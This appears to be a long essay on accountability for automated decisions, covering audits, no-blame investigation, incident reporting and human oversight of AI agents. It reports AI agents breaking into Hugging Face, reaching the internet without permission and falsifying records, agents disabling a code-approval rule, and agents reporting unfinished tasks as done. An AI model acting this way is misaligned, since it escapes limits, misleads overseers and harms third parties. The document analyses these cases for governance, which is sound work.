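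A company also has a reason to show its auditor as little as it can, because a thorough report could be used against it in court. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. Illinois addresses this problem by requiring that auditors be given access, and California by requiring that gaps in the evidence be disclosed. New York's rules leave the auditor and the employer to work out access themselves.

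Before these systems existed, the accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The audit may then become a ritual that reassures people without affecting the work, or it may change the work by leading staff to focus on whatever the auditors count.

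Both could happen at the benefits office. The office could write a procedure for unreadable letters, have the staff sign it and pass its audit without anyone ever opening a letter to see whether the procedure works. Or, if auditors count complete files, officers could spend their time chasing missing forms instead of reading the letters.

The Illinois law is open to Power's objection because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the developer's own plan. A developer can be fined for breaking its plan, which gives it a reason to promise less. The law requires the plan to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Power's objection applies less to an audit that re-decides a random sample of claims, because that tests the decisions themselves.

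### Is an auditor a forum?

An auditor who questions and judges an organisation can be part of a forum in Bovens's sense, even if another body has to impose the consequences.

New York's auditors hardly qualify as a forum. They calculate ratios but do not have to ask the employer to justify them, and nobody has the job of deciding whether a ratio is acceptable. The city enforces only the duties to have the audit, publish the summary and notify candidates. Auditors produce evidence, such as a low ratio, that a rejected candidate could use in a discrimination lawsuit like Mobley's case against Workday, where the court would be the forum. SB 813 also treats audits as evidence, making them relevant but not conclusive.

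Illinois comes closer, because the auditor examines the developer's conduct, reports the developer's reasons for departing from the law, and judges whether it has substantially complied. The Attorney General can then sue. Together, the auditor and the Attorney General are a forum for the public, but people harmed by a system cannot sue under the law. AB 1405 makes the auditor an actor too, since she must answer to a state agency for how she works.

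None of these American laws entitles the claimant to be told why she was refused. Canada's directive requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of a decision and tell them how to challenge it. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and, in many high-risk cases, ask the deployer what part the system played in a decision about them. People need these rights as well as audits, because an error rate for 3,200 people does not explain why one of them was refused.

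An audit can still help individuals. If the auditor checks 3,200 eligible applicants in each group and finds error rates of 10% and 8%, she has identified 576 people whom the office wrongly refused. The office should reopen their claims, and a law could require this with little extra work, since officers have already read the files. To help people outside the sample, the office would have to publish the results by type of claim. If the claimant's letter was badly scanned and the audit shows that the model gets 40% of such claims wrong, the claimant can take that figure to the tribunal and ask it to read the original letter.

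## Can investigation without blame count as accountability?

Auditors find faults by checking decisions, but often a staff member already knows about them. Suppose a clerk at the benefits office notices that the scanner glass has been dirty for a week and that every letter she scanned came out grey. If she tells the director, the office can scan the letters again and reopen the refusals. But if she expects to lose her job for it, she may wipe the glass and say nothing. The model makes about 400 mistakes a year on badly scanned letters, so silence about one week's letters leaves about eight wrong decisions uncorrected.

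Safety researchers in aviation and medicine developed "just culture," which treats honest error as something to learn from and reserves punishment for reckless or intentional wrongdoing. Some people now want similar protection for companies that report AI failures.

### Where the line falls

The British psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An organisation learns about most of its near misses only if the people involved report them, and they won't if they expect punishment. Reason opposed a blanket amnesty, because staff also lose trust in an employer that tolerates outrageous conduct. He estimated that roughly one unsafe act in ten deserves punishment. To identify those acts, he recommended asking whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

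David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought the approach to hospitals in a 2001 primer. Many hospitals now use a version that distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | At the benefits office | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An officer misreads a date in a doctor's letter | Support her and fix whatever made the slip likely |
| Risky habit | She has stopped opening the original letters because the model is usually right | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut |
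| Recklessness | She signs refusals unopened, knowing that many of them rest on unreadable letters | Punish her |

The response depends on the conduct, not the damage. An officer who misreads a date gets the same treatment whether an appeal catches the mistake or the claimant loses her home.

Risky habits are the hardest to handle. If everyone in the office has stopped opening letters, none of them is to blame under Reason's question, since a colleague would have done the same. The director then has to ask why they all stopped, and the cause may be the target she set.

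Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and former airline pilot, objects in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between error and recklessness after the event, when they know how things turned out and the risk looks obvious. He therefore thinks it matters most who gets to draw it. A director who allowed an officer forty seconds per claim has an interest in the answer when she judges whether that officer was reckless.

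### Separating the people who learn from the people who punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the other airlines never heard about the incident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead.

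According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot and keeps no copy, and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The programme's protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. The FAA has since extended the principle to industry groups. Ryan's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (2026) describes an October 2026 order that protects certain safety information these groups share voluntarily, except where it reveals reckless or criminal conduct.

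European law both requires and protects reporting. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers to report listed events, normally within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise these workers for what they report unless the workers acted wilfully or showed a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies.

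International aviation rules similarly separate accident investigation from blame, making prevention the investigators' sole aim. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. English courts protect these reports less. In 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed an air accident report as evidence in a claim for damages. In both countries, the families of dead passengers can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges.

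An investigation that assigns no blame can also reveal more than a trial. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's management as well as the driver, while the criminal case concerned only her.

Investigation without blame helps only if investigators publish their findings, and they don't always do so. According to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), national agencies have published too few accident reports to generate recommendations that could make flying safer.

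### More reports, and perhaps more safety

Denmark passed a law in 2001 that kept air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly. The following year, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. A jump this large is hard to explain except by the new law. But the figures reflect how willing people were to report, so they don't show whether Danish skies became safer.

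The European Commission's review of Regulation 376/2014 found that people submitted more reports and more complete ones, but it also found difficulties with just culture. According to the review's text on EU Monitor, readers can often identify the people involved in an event at a small organisation even after their names have been removed. The review could not establish whether organisations had properly adopted the internal just-culture rules that the regulation requires. Accidents were also becoming rarer for other reasons, such as better aircraft, so the decline in accidents does not show how much the reports contributed.

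The results in hospitals are less encouraging. In a study published in 2018, Marc Edwards surveyed 270 American hospitals, about four in five of which had adopted just culture. He found little evidence that this had made their staff less afraid of blame. A hospital can hold a training day and print the table of three behaviours without changing how it treats nurses who report mistakes.

None of these studies randomly assigned organisations to just culture. Their evidence that legal protection increases reporting is stronger than their evidence that it prevents harm. At the benefits office, more reports may be enough, because the director can act on the clerk's report about the scanner the same afternoon.

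### Paying without asking who was at fault

The clerk's report does not pay the claimant's debts, but a country can compensate people without finding fault, as New Zealand does. Since 1974, its accident scheme has covered people injured by accident, even if they caused it themselves. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces up to 80% of lost earnings. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund it, along with general taxes. Since 2005, patients injured by medical treatment have not had to show that a doctor made an error.

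In exchange, injured people give up the right to sue for compensation. They can still seek exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer, but only for conduct that was close to deliberate. The scheme also excludes most illness. Someone who can no longer walk after a fall receives most of their former wage, but someone who can no longer walk because of a disease may have to live on a means-tested benefit.

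New Zealanders who want an explanation must look elsewhere, for example to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official who investigates complaints about care. In a 2006 study, Marie Bismark and colleagues examined what 154 injured patients had asked the commissioner for. About half wanted something done to prevent the same harm to others, and about 40% wanted an explanation or apology. Fewer than one in five wanted money, and about one in eight wanted someone disciplined. The patients had a separate route to compensation, which probably explains why so few asked for money, but many still wanted an answer.

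A fund to compensate people who are wrongly refused would be affordable. If the model wrongly refuses 200 eligible people a year and each loses €5,000, a levy of €100 on each of the 10,000 claims would cover the losses. Applicants would have to show only that the refusal was wrong. But a flat levy would give the developer no reason to fix the scan reading. If the fund also replaced lawsuits, as New Zealand's does, no court would ask the developer why it hadn't fixed the problem.

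### No-blame inspectors for cars, and perhaps for AI

A model does not hide its mistakes for fear of losing its job, so it does not need the protection of just culture. The people who build, buy and supervise it still do, because they see things that can't be explained from the logs.

Britain plans to have no-blame investigators for self-driving cars. Section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives inspectors the task of identifying, understanding and reducing the risks of harm from authorised vehicles. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The section was not in force when the Act became law and must be brought into force separately. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, includes a section on incident investigation.

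The same Act lets the government fine the company responsible for a self-driving car, and it gives the user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives. An engineer can therefore speak frankly to an inspector about a braking fault while a separate part of government decides whether to punish her employer, but only if the inspectors do not pass on what she says.

Proposals for other AI systems mostly concern reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. By this definition, the refusal the claimant received is an incident, and so is a refusal that an officer caught before posting it. The paper draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and finds that designers must choose, among other things, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory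 and whether reporters stay anonymous.

AI companies have less to gain from reporting than pilots do. TinyFish compares NASA's programme with SAFE, an AI alliance's reporting scheme in which reports go to the alliance itself and companies get no legal protection for disclosing a failure. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

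### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face?

In the July 2026 attack that DeBardeleben discusses, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, two outside organisations published theirs. METR tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms on which they worked:

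- OpenAI asked them to investigate. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.
- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, after an initial plan for two, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.
- OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could request more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model that did most of the damage.
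- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged, such as some details about how the main model was trained.

The investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but they acknowledge that their findings could be wrong. There was too much material for them to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records.

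The most important limit was which questions the investigation covered. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, covering which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated or whether its planned fixes would work, and OpenAI reported on its own conduct.

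OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Reporting systems are supposed to prevent this kind of failure, in which people who had seen the problem did not reach the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was afraid to speak, and the team may not have known whom to tell.

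The reports also left gaps. OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, and it included less technical evidence than Hugging Face had in its own account a month earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI also take the NTSB as their model. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

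| Investigator | Who decides to investigate | How it gets evidence | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, after an airliner crash | The law requires it | Can compel documents and testimony | The NTSB |
| METR and Redwood, after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI supplied it | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact |
| Board proposed by Senator Edward Markey | The board | Could compel documents and testimony | The board, which would have to publish its findings |

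The company quarantined the main model, delayed its largest training runs and increased its monitoring. Public bodies were less involved in the response. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) that Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including those during training and testing, and independent investigation of the serious ones. It would also require developers to preserve specified data and follow through on their fixes.

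Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had "redacted many important details". By then, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules that include incident reporting.

Two bills would create permanent investigators. Markey's bill would set up an independent five-member board with the power to compel evidence and a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 18 November, would put a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that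 this board could not enforce anything or assign civil or criminal liability. Both bills are aimed at major cyber incidents, so neither would help someone wrongly denied a benefit by a model.

### When a company asks for no blame

Just culture began as protection for individuals against employers who could ruin them. Nobody can make a clerk admit something only she knows, so her office has to earn her trust. A company that asks for the same protection is in a different position, because a regulator can demand its records and question its staff under oath.

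Protecting companies also does more harm to victims. If the law only stops claimants from using a company's incident report in court, they can still prove their case in other ways. But if the company escapes liability for any harm it reports, the developer could report the scan fault and owe the claimant nothing. IAPS's proposal to protect companies from liability "arising from participation" seems closer to the first kind of protection, but lawmakers would need to make the distinction explicit in the law.

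The other objection is that the office does not owe learning to anyone in particular. If it repairs the model after the clerk's report, next year's applicants benefit, but the claimant's refusal stands. She can complain that the office has not answered her, but she cannot complain in the same way that it has learned too little. An inspector might record her refusal as one of 200 without telling her it was a mistake.

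A no-blame investigation meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability. Investigators obtain information, ask questions and publish a judgment about causes, but they usually cannot impose consequences. Their recommendations can still carry some force. In the United States, the Department of Transportation must formally reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. An investigation therefore needs another body that can act on its findings. METR and Redwood had no such body, and they had agreed not to judge the company's conduct.

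### Who was hurt, and what do they need?

Dekker answers the complaint that no-blame systems let people off by contrasting two responses to harm. The retributive response asks which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what the punishment should be. The restorative response asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. It requires people who caused harm to face those they hurt and tell them what happened, which can be harder than accepting a warning letter. On this view, accountability means giving an account, and dismissing the person who knows what happened can prevent that.

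In the benefits case, the refusal hurt the claimant. She needs her arrears, the cost of her loan and a truthful explanation, and the office must provide them. It may need the developer to explain why the model did not use the letter. Other people whose letters were badly scanned were also hurt, though they may not know it, and the office must find them and reopen their claims. Dekker would also count the officer who signed the refusal among those hurt. She may need to hear that the scan was at fault, and the director owes her enough time to read future files.

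This answers the objection that learning is owed to nobody, because each need belongs to a person and each obligation is assigned to a named party. It also covers harms that involve no wrongdoing, where punishment would be unfair.

The evidence that investigation without blame works is limited. Manjot Kaur, Dekker and colleagues (2019) studied Mersey Care, a health trust in north-west England that adopted a restorative approach in 2016. Suspensions and dismissals fell, staff reported more adverse events, and the researchers estimated a saving of about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's costs. However, they compared one trust with its own past and assumed that the policy caused about half of the fall in salary costs. Two of the researchers were also senior executives at the trust. They measured what changed for staff, but not whether patients felt that anyone had answered to them.

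New Zealand has tried this approach with patients. People injured by surgical mesh generally could not sue for compensation because of the country's accident scheme, and many felt that nobody had listened. In 2019 the health ministry arranged restorative meetings and other ways for them to be heard, and more than 600 people described what had happened to them. The ministry agreed to a list of changes, but patients were still campaigning years later, and the government did not pause the use of mesh for stress incontinence until 2023.

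The restorative questions also give the party that did the harm a great deal of control if it is much stronger than the person it hurt. A company can sincerely decide that its victims need an apology and a monitoring plan. Some victims want punishment, which a restorative process has no good way to provide. The claimant is better placed if she can leave the meeting, go to the tribunal, and use everything she learned in her appeal. Using that information, however, conflicts with the confidentiality that persuaded the clerk to speak. One way to ease the conflict is to keep the clerk's name and words out of the appeal while requiring the office to tell every affected applicant, in writing, that her letter was unreadable.

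## Can a person answer for an AI agent whose actions nobody reviews?

So far, the model at the benefits office has only recommended an answer on each claim, and an officer could, at least in principle, look at every answer. Suppose the office replaces it with an AI agent, software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The agent reads the claim, asks the surgery for a missing letter, follows up with the specialist, updates the record, works out the payment and closes the file. If each claim takes seven or eight such steps, the office's 10,000 claims a year come to about 300 steps every working day.

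An officer who must approve 300 decisions in eight hours has 96 seconds for each, without a break. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the office needs more than six officers for the checking, and they might as well do the work themselves.

The office could instead let the agent run and check the totals each month, but that can be too late. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary, but it turns students down most often because they tend to ask at short notice. Each refusal looks reasonable, and a student may go weeks without supervision before a monthly count reveals the pattern. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a good reason, until the confidential work is circulating widely.

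### What happens to people who approve every step

Programmers already work this way, because coding agents often ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work with its agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The officer with 96 seconds per step would reach her fiftieth step after eighty minutes.

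Anthropic published these figures while replacing the requests with its own automatic check, so it had a commercial reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs.

Even an alert reviewer cannot judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The officer would be in the same position if the agent asked her to approve "update record" and the update closed the claim.

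It is harder to tell whether reviewers grow careless over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review at the end than at the start. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of quality. Inside Anthropic, staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so some of the decline in scrutiny may be reasonable.

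Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires, much as relying on autopilot wears down a pilot's flying skills. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If a tired officer accepts a confident summary, the agent learns to write more like it, and the next officer finds it even easier to agree. They infer this risk from other research and did not test it themselves.

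More encouragingly, Anthropic's figures also show that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents before starting work. They may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones, but they evidently read the plans. This suggests that people's attention is better spent on the terms of the work than on each step.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the person's work to before and after the agent acts. A good manager delegates in a similar way, by setting goals and limits and later judging the results. But an employee picks up unwritten expectations from colleagues and can say whether she has understood them. An agent may do neither reliably, so the research leader has to write down what matters to her. Her written agenda covers four things:

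- the purposes of the work, and which comes first when they conflict;
- the limits on what the agent may do, which files it may open and whom it may contact;
- the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to her students;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask her, such as a request unlike any it has handled.

Much of this comes from her roles. She owes time to her students because she supervises them, and she must protect unpublished work because her institution requires it. Many of the considerations have exceptions that nobody could list in full. For example, the agent may decline unexpected press requests, but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

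The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she reads what it did, notices what she left out, and revises the agenda for the next round. For example, she might see that it declined students and realize she had assumed their priority without stating it. For this to work, the software must accept reasons that have exceptions, keep records she can compare with the agenda, and adopt her changes promptly.

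According to Baum and colleagues, a person who delegates to an agent has a duty to guard against the harm it may do. She fulfils that duty by setting, inspecting and revising the terms. If harm follows anyway, she must still answer for it, which is Kiener's strict moral answerability applied to agents. On this view, an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough to make her answerable, even if she could not have foreseen the particular message that did the damage.

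She owes the answer to the people whose interests the agenda was supposed to protect, such as the student. She can defend the refusals, admit that they were wrong but explain why she is not to blame, or apologise. The student is entitled to a reply even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

### Four ways it can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure by where in this cycle something goes wrong. The table applies them to the declined students.

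| Failure | What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader never wrote that students come before routine meetings | The research leader |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software turned it into "accept students when the diary is empty" | The developer |
| Compliance | The software recorded the priority correctly, and the agent declined the students anyway | The developer |
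| Inspection | The records show the refusals, but she never read them | The research leader, or the developer if the records are unreadable |

She may also deserve blame for a poor agenda or a skipped inspection if she could reasonably have done better. If she and the developer have both done their part and a student still suffers, she is answerable for the harm but not to blame. Sometimes she and the developer must each answer in full for the same harm.

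The student, however, cannot tell the rows of the table apart, because all she sees is a declined meeting. The research leader will say that she wrote the priority down, and the developer will say that the leader wrote it vaguely. Settling this requires the agenda as it stood that day, the form in which the software stored it, and a record of what the agent did. Without these, the two people who owe the student an answer may each blame the other.

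### Luck and paperwork

Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda, and neither mentions students. One leader's students book weeks ahead, so nothing goes wrong, but the other leader loses a student. The difference is luck, which seems a poor basis for treating the leaders differently.

Baum and colleagues reply that luck affects whether a leader's answer for what her agent does ends as a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault, but not whether she owes an answer. They think accepting some bad luck is part of holding any role. This separates bad luck from fault in principle, but Dekker's warning about hindsight still applies to whoever hears the complaint. It would be fairer to ask whether a careful colleague who read the agenda before the first message went out would have noticed the omission.

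They also acknowledge that the agenda may create an illusion of control. A research leader could write a fine agenda, file a review every month and change nothing. They concede that their proposal makes this pretence easier to recognise but cannot prevent it.

The illusion can also arise when nobody is pretending, because inspection is itself a form of human review. At the benefits office, the agent takes about 1,500 steps a week. An officer who reads 50 of them at random, at 96 seconds each, needs 80 minutes. If 2% of the steps are wrong and she recognises errors when she sees them, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one in any week, so she will probably catch a recurring fault before long. But if the agent makes a single disastrous mistake that week, she has a one in 30 chance of reading that step.

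Reading the agent's steps one at a time would not reveal the problem with the students either. If the agent declined 12 of 20 requests from students and 16 of 80 from everyone else, the research leader would have to compare those counts to notice. Inspection can therefore reveal patterns if the records are sorted well, but somebody has to prevent rare disasters in advance.

### What the office would need

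The office can decide in advance which steps the agent may take alone. Writing about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests judging this partly by how serious an action is and whether anyone can undo it. The agent could send a surgery a second reminder without asking. It could prepare a refusal letter but hold it overnight so that an officer can withdraw it before it is posted. It should need a person's agreement before stopping a payment that someone lives on.

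These limits must be outside the agent's reach. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads a small engineering team and runs many coding agents through his own account. The company required a second person to approve each change to its product, but his account could switch that rule off. During one week of security repairs, agents switched it off for individual changes. OpenAI had also relied on containment that failed in the Hugging Face attack.

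A rule that makes the agent stop and ask a person is useful only if it leaves that person enough time to review the case. The benefits office refuses about 4,000 claims a year, or 16 each working day. If the agent must hand over every proposed refusal and nothing else, one officer has half an hour for each instead of 96 seconds per step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to notice a handover and then to take competent control. It also points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows.

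Even with half an hour to review a claim, the officer depends on what the agent put in the file. If it never chased the specialist, she will read a claim with no specialist's letter and may reasonably agree to refuse it. She needs to see what the agent looked for and failed to get, as well as what it found.

The office also needs a named owner for the agent, and records that show which decisions the owner made. After Bashi AI tightened its rules in October, all 263 changes that people or their agents made to its main code had the required approval. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, without recording which. The case comes from one small company, and Manji was studying his own work, but it shows that a log can include a person's name without showing whether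 that person decided anything. He recommends keeping separate records of who had the authority to decide and whose account was used.

A usable log connects each action to what led to it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a chain from the source data to the system's conclusions, the decision, the action and its effects, with an entry for each handover between agents. For a refusal, the chain would include the letters the agent read, the term of the agenda it relied on and the message it sent. The agent's own account is not enough, because agents in tests cited by Baum and colleagues reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw records.

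Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their requirements. Where an agent could do serious harm and such oversight is necessary, they think people should postpone using it until it meets them. They also limit their account to one person supervising her own agents, and leave institutions for later work. At a benefits office, parliament writes the eligibility rules, the director sets the agent's limits and officers read the logs. The director could answer for the limits and an officer for her inspections, but somebody would still have to answer for faults that arise between their roles, such as when an officer spots a problem but cannot change the agenda.

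### Is setting the terms a decision?

If the research leader told the agent to decline every meeting on a teaching day, she decided those cases and the agent only applied her rule. If she told it to weigh her students' needs against her deadlines, she chose the agent and what it should consider, but the agent decided whether to accept the meeting, because her instruction allowed either answer for the same agenda.

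The office can tell the two apart by asking whether someone with only the agenda and the facts of a claim could say what the result must be. That person could if the applicant's savings are over the limit, but probably could not if the specialist's letter contradicts the family doctor's.

Baum and colleagues argue that the research leader's duty is enough to make her answerable, even if she did not decide each case. A person can therefore answer for actions nobody reviewed if she set real limits and can find out what happened. But when the outcome depended on the agent's judgment, she can explain only why she trusted the agent with that kind of claim. A claimant who asks why the specialist's letter counted for less than the family doctor's would have to rely on the agent's record, and no person could confirm that record from her own reasoning.

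## Which decisions, if any, should a person still make?

Institutions, liability rules and audits can help a claimant a great deal, but only a human decision-maker gives her someone who weighed her case and can explain how. How much that matters depends on the decision and on how many human mistakes a machine would avoid.

### What a human decision costs

When officers decide all 10,000 claims alone, they make 1,500 errors a year, 700 more than the model. Suppose a tired officer refuses a claim that the model would have approved. The claimant can complain that the office had a more reliable way to decide and chose not to use it. He would take little comfort in having had a person read his file, since that person misread it. For this reason, some legal scholars argue that the law should sometimes require institutions to automate.

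In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers whether a general right to a human decision could be justified by people's accuracy across the whole population, individuals' interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machines giving each case too little thought, or automation's harm to third parties. He argues that none of these justifies such a right. He proposes instead that people should be able to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in court, which he thinks can usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes his position as a call for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

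The claimant would have a strong case under Huq's right, because a small audit would have shown the office how poorly the model handles badly scanned letters. A claimant with a clear scan would have a weaker case, because even a good model can be wrong about him.

Having a person decide does not always reduce accuracy. Officers do better than the model on the 1,000 claims with bad scans, so the office should want them to decide those anyway. Suppose it also gives them 1,000 claims with clear scans because the applicants' doctors disagree. If these claims are as hard as the average, officers will get about 150 wrong, compared with about 44 for the model, so having officers decide them adds about 106 errors.

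That figure means less than it seems to, though. When two doctors disagree about how far someone can walk, two careful officers may reach different answers, and there may be no fact that makes one of them wrong. The argument from accuracy is strongest where a correct answer exists and someone can check it later.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the claim that people catch errors machines miss to become less convincing as machines improve. They instead defend human judgment by appeal to role-reversibility, the idea that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. They would therefore accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could be a defendant next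 year, so she can think "there but for the grace of god" in a way that a machine cannot.

A decider who is subject to the rules she applies has a reason to care what they do to people, because they could do the same to her. She has that reason even if nobody would punish her for a bad decision. But the exposure is often only formal, since a well-paid judge, for example, is unlikely ever to stand trial for stealing nappies.

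Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop a ruling group from imposing penalties that its own members never face. A machine that sentenced everyone, including the legislators who adopted it, could also do this.

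Mercy is harder to automate, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that nobody could automate it even in principle. They hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that role-reversibility makes it possible. Suppose a carer took money from the till in the week her mother was dying. A judge can be moved by that even if nobody thought to list it as a reason for a shorter sentence. A programmer could add bereavement to the list, but it would then be a rule that anyone who fitted it could claim.

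A judge can show mercy unevenly, since it is easier to imagine yourself in the place of a defendant who resembles you. The person who shows mercy also need not be the one who set the sentence, as when presidents and governors pardon people whom others sentenced. The argument from mercy therefore supports giving some human the power to reduce a sentence, but it doesn't show that a human must choose the sentence.

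### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some decisions need a person even if a machine would always reach the same conclusion as a human expert. The argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe people simply because they are moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an official refuses to fund a treatment that would save a patient, Susienka thinks a person must grasp what the decision means for that particular life and endorse it as their own. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks software cannot do it because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reads out the software's conclusion does not do it either.

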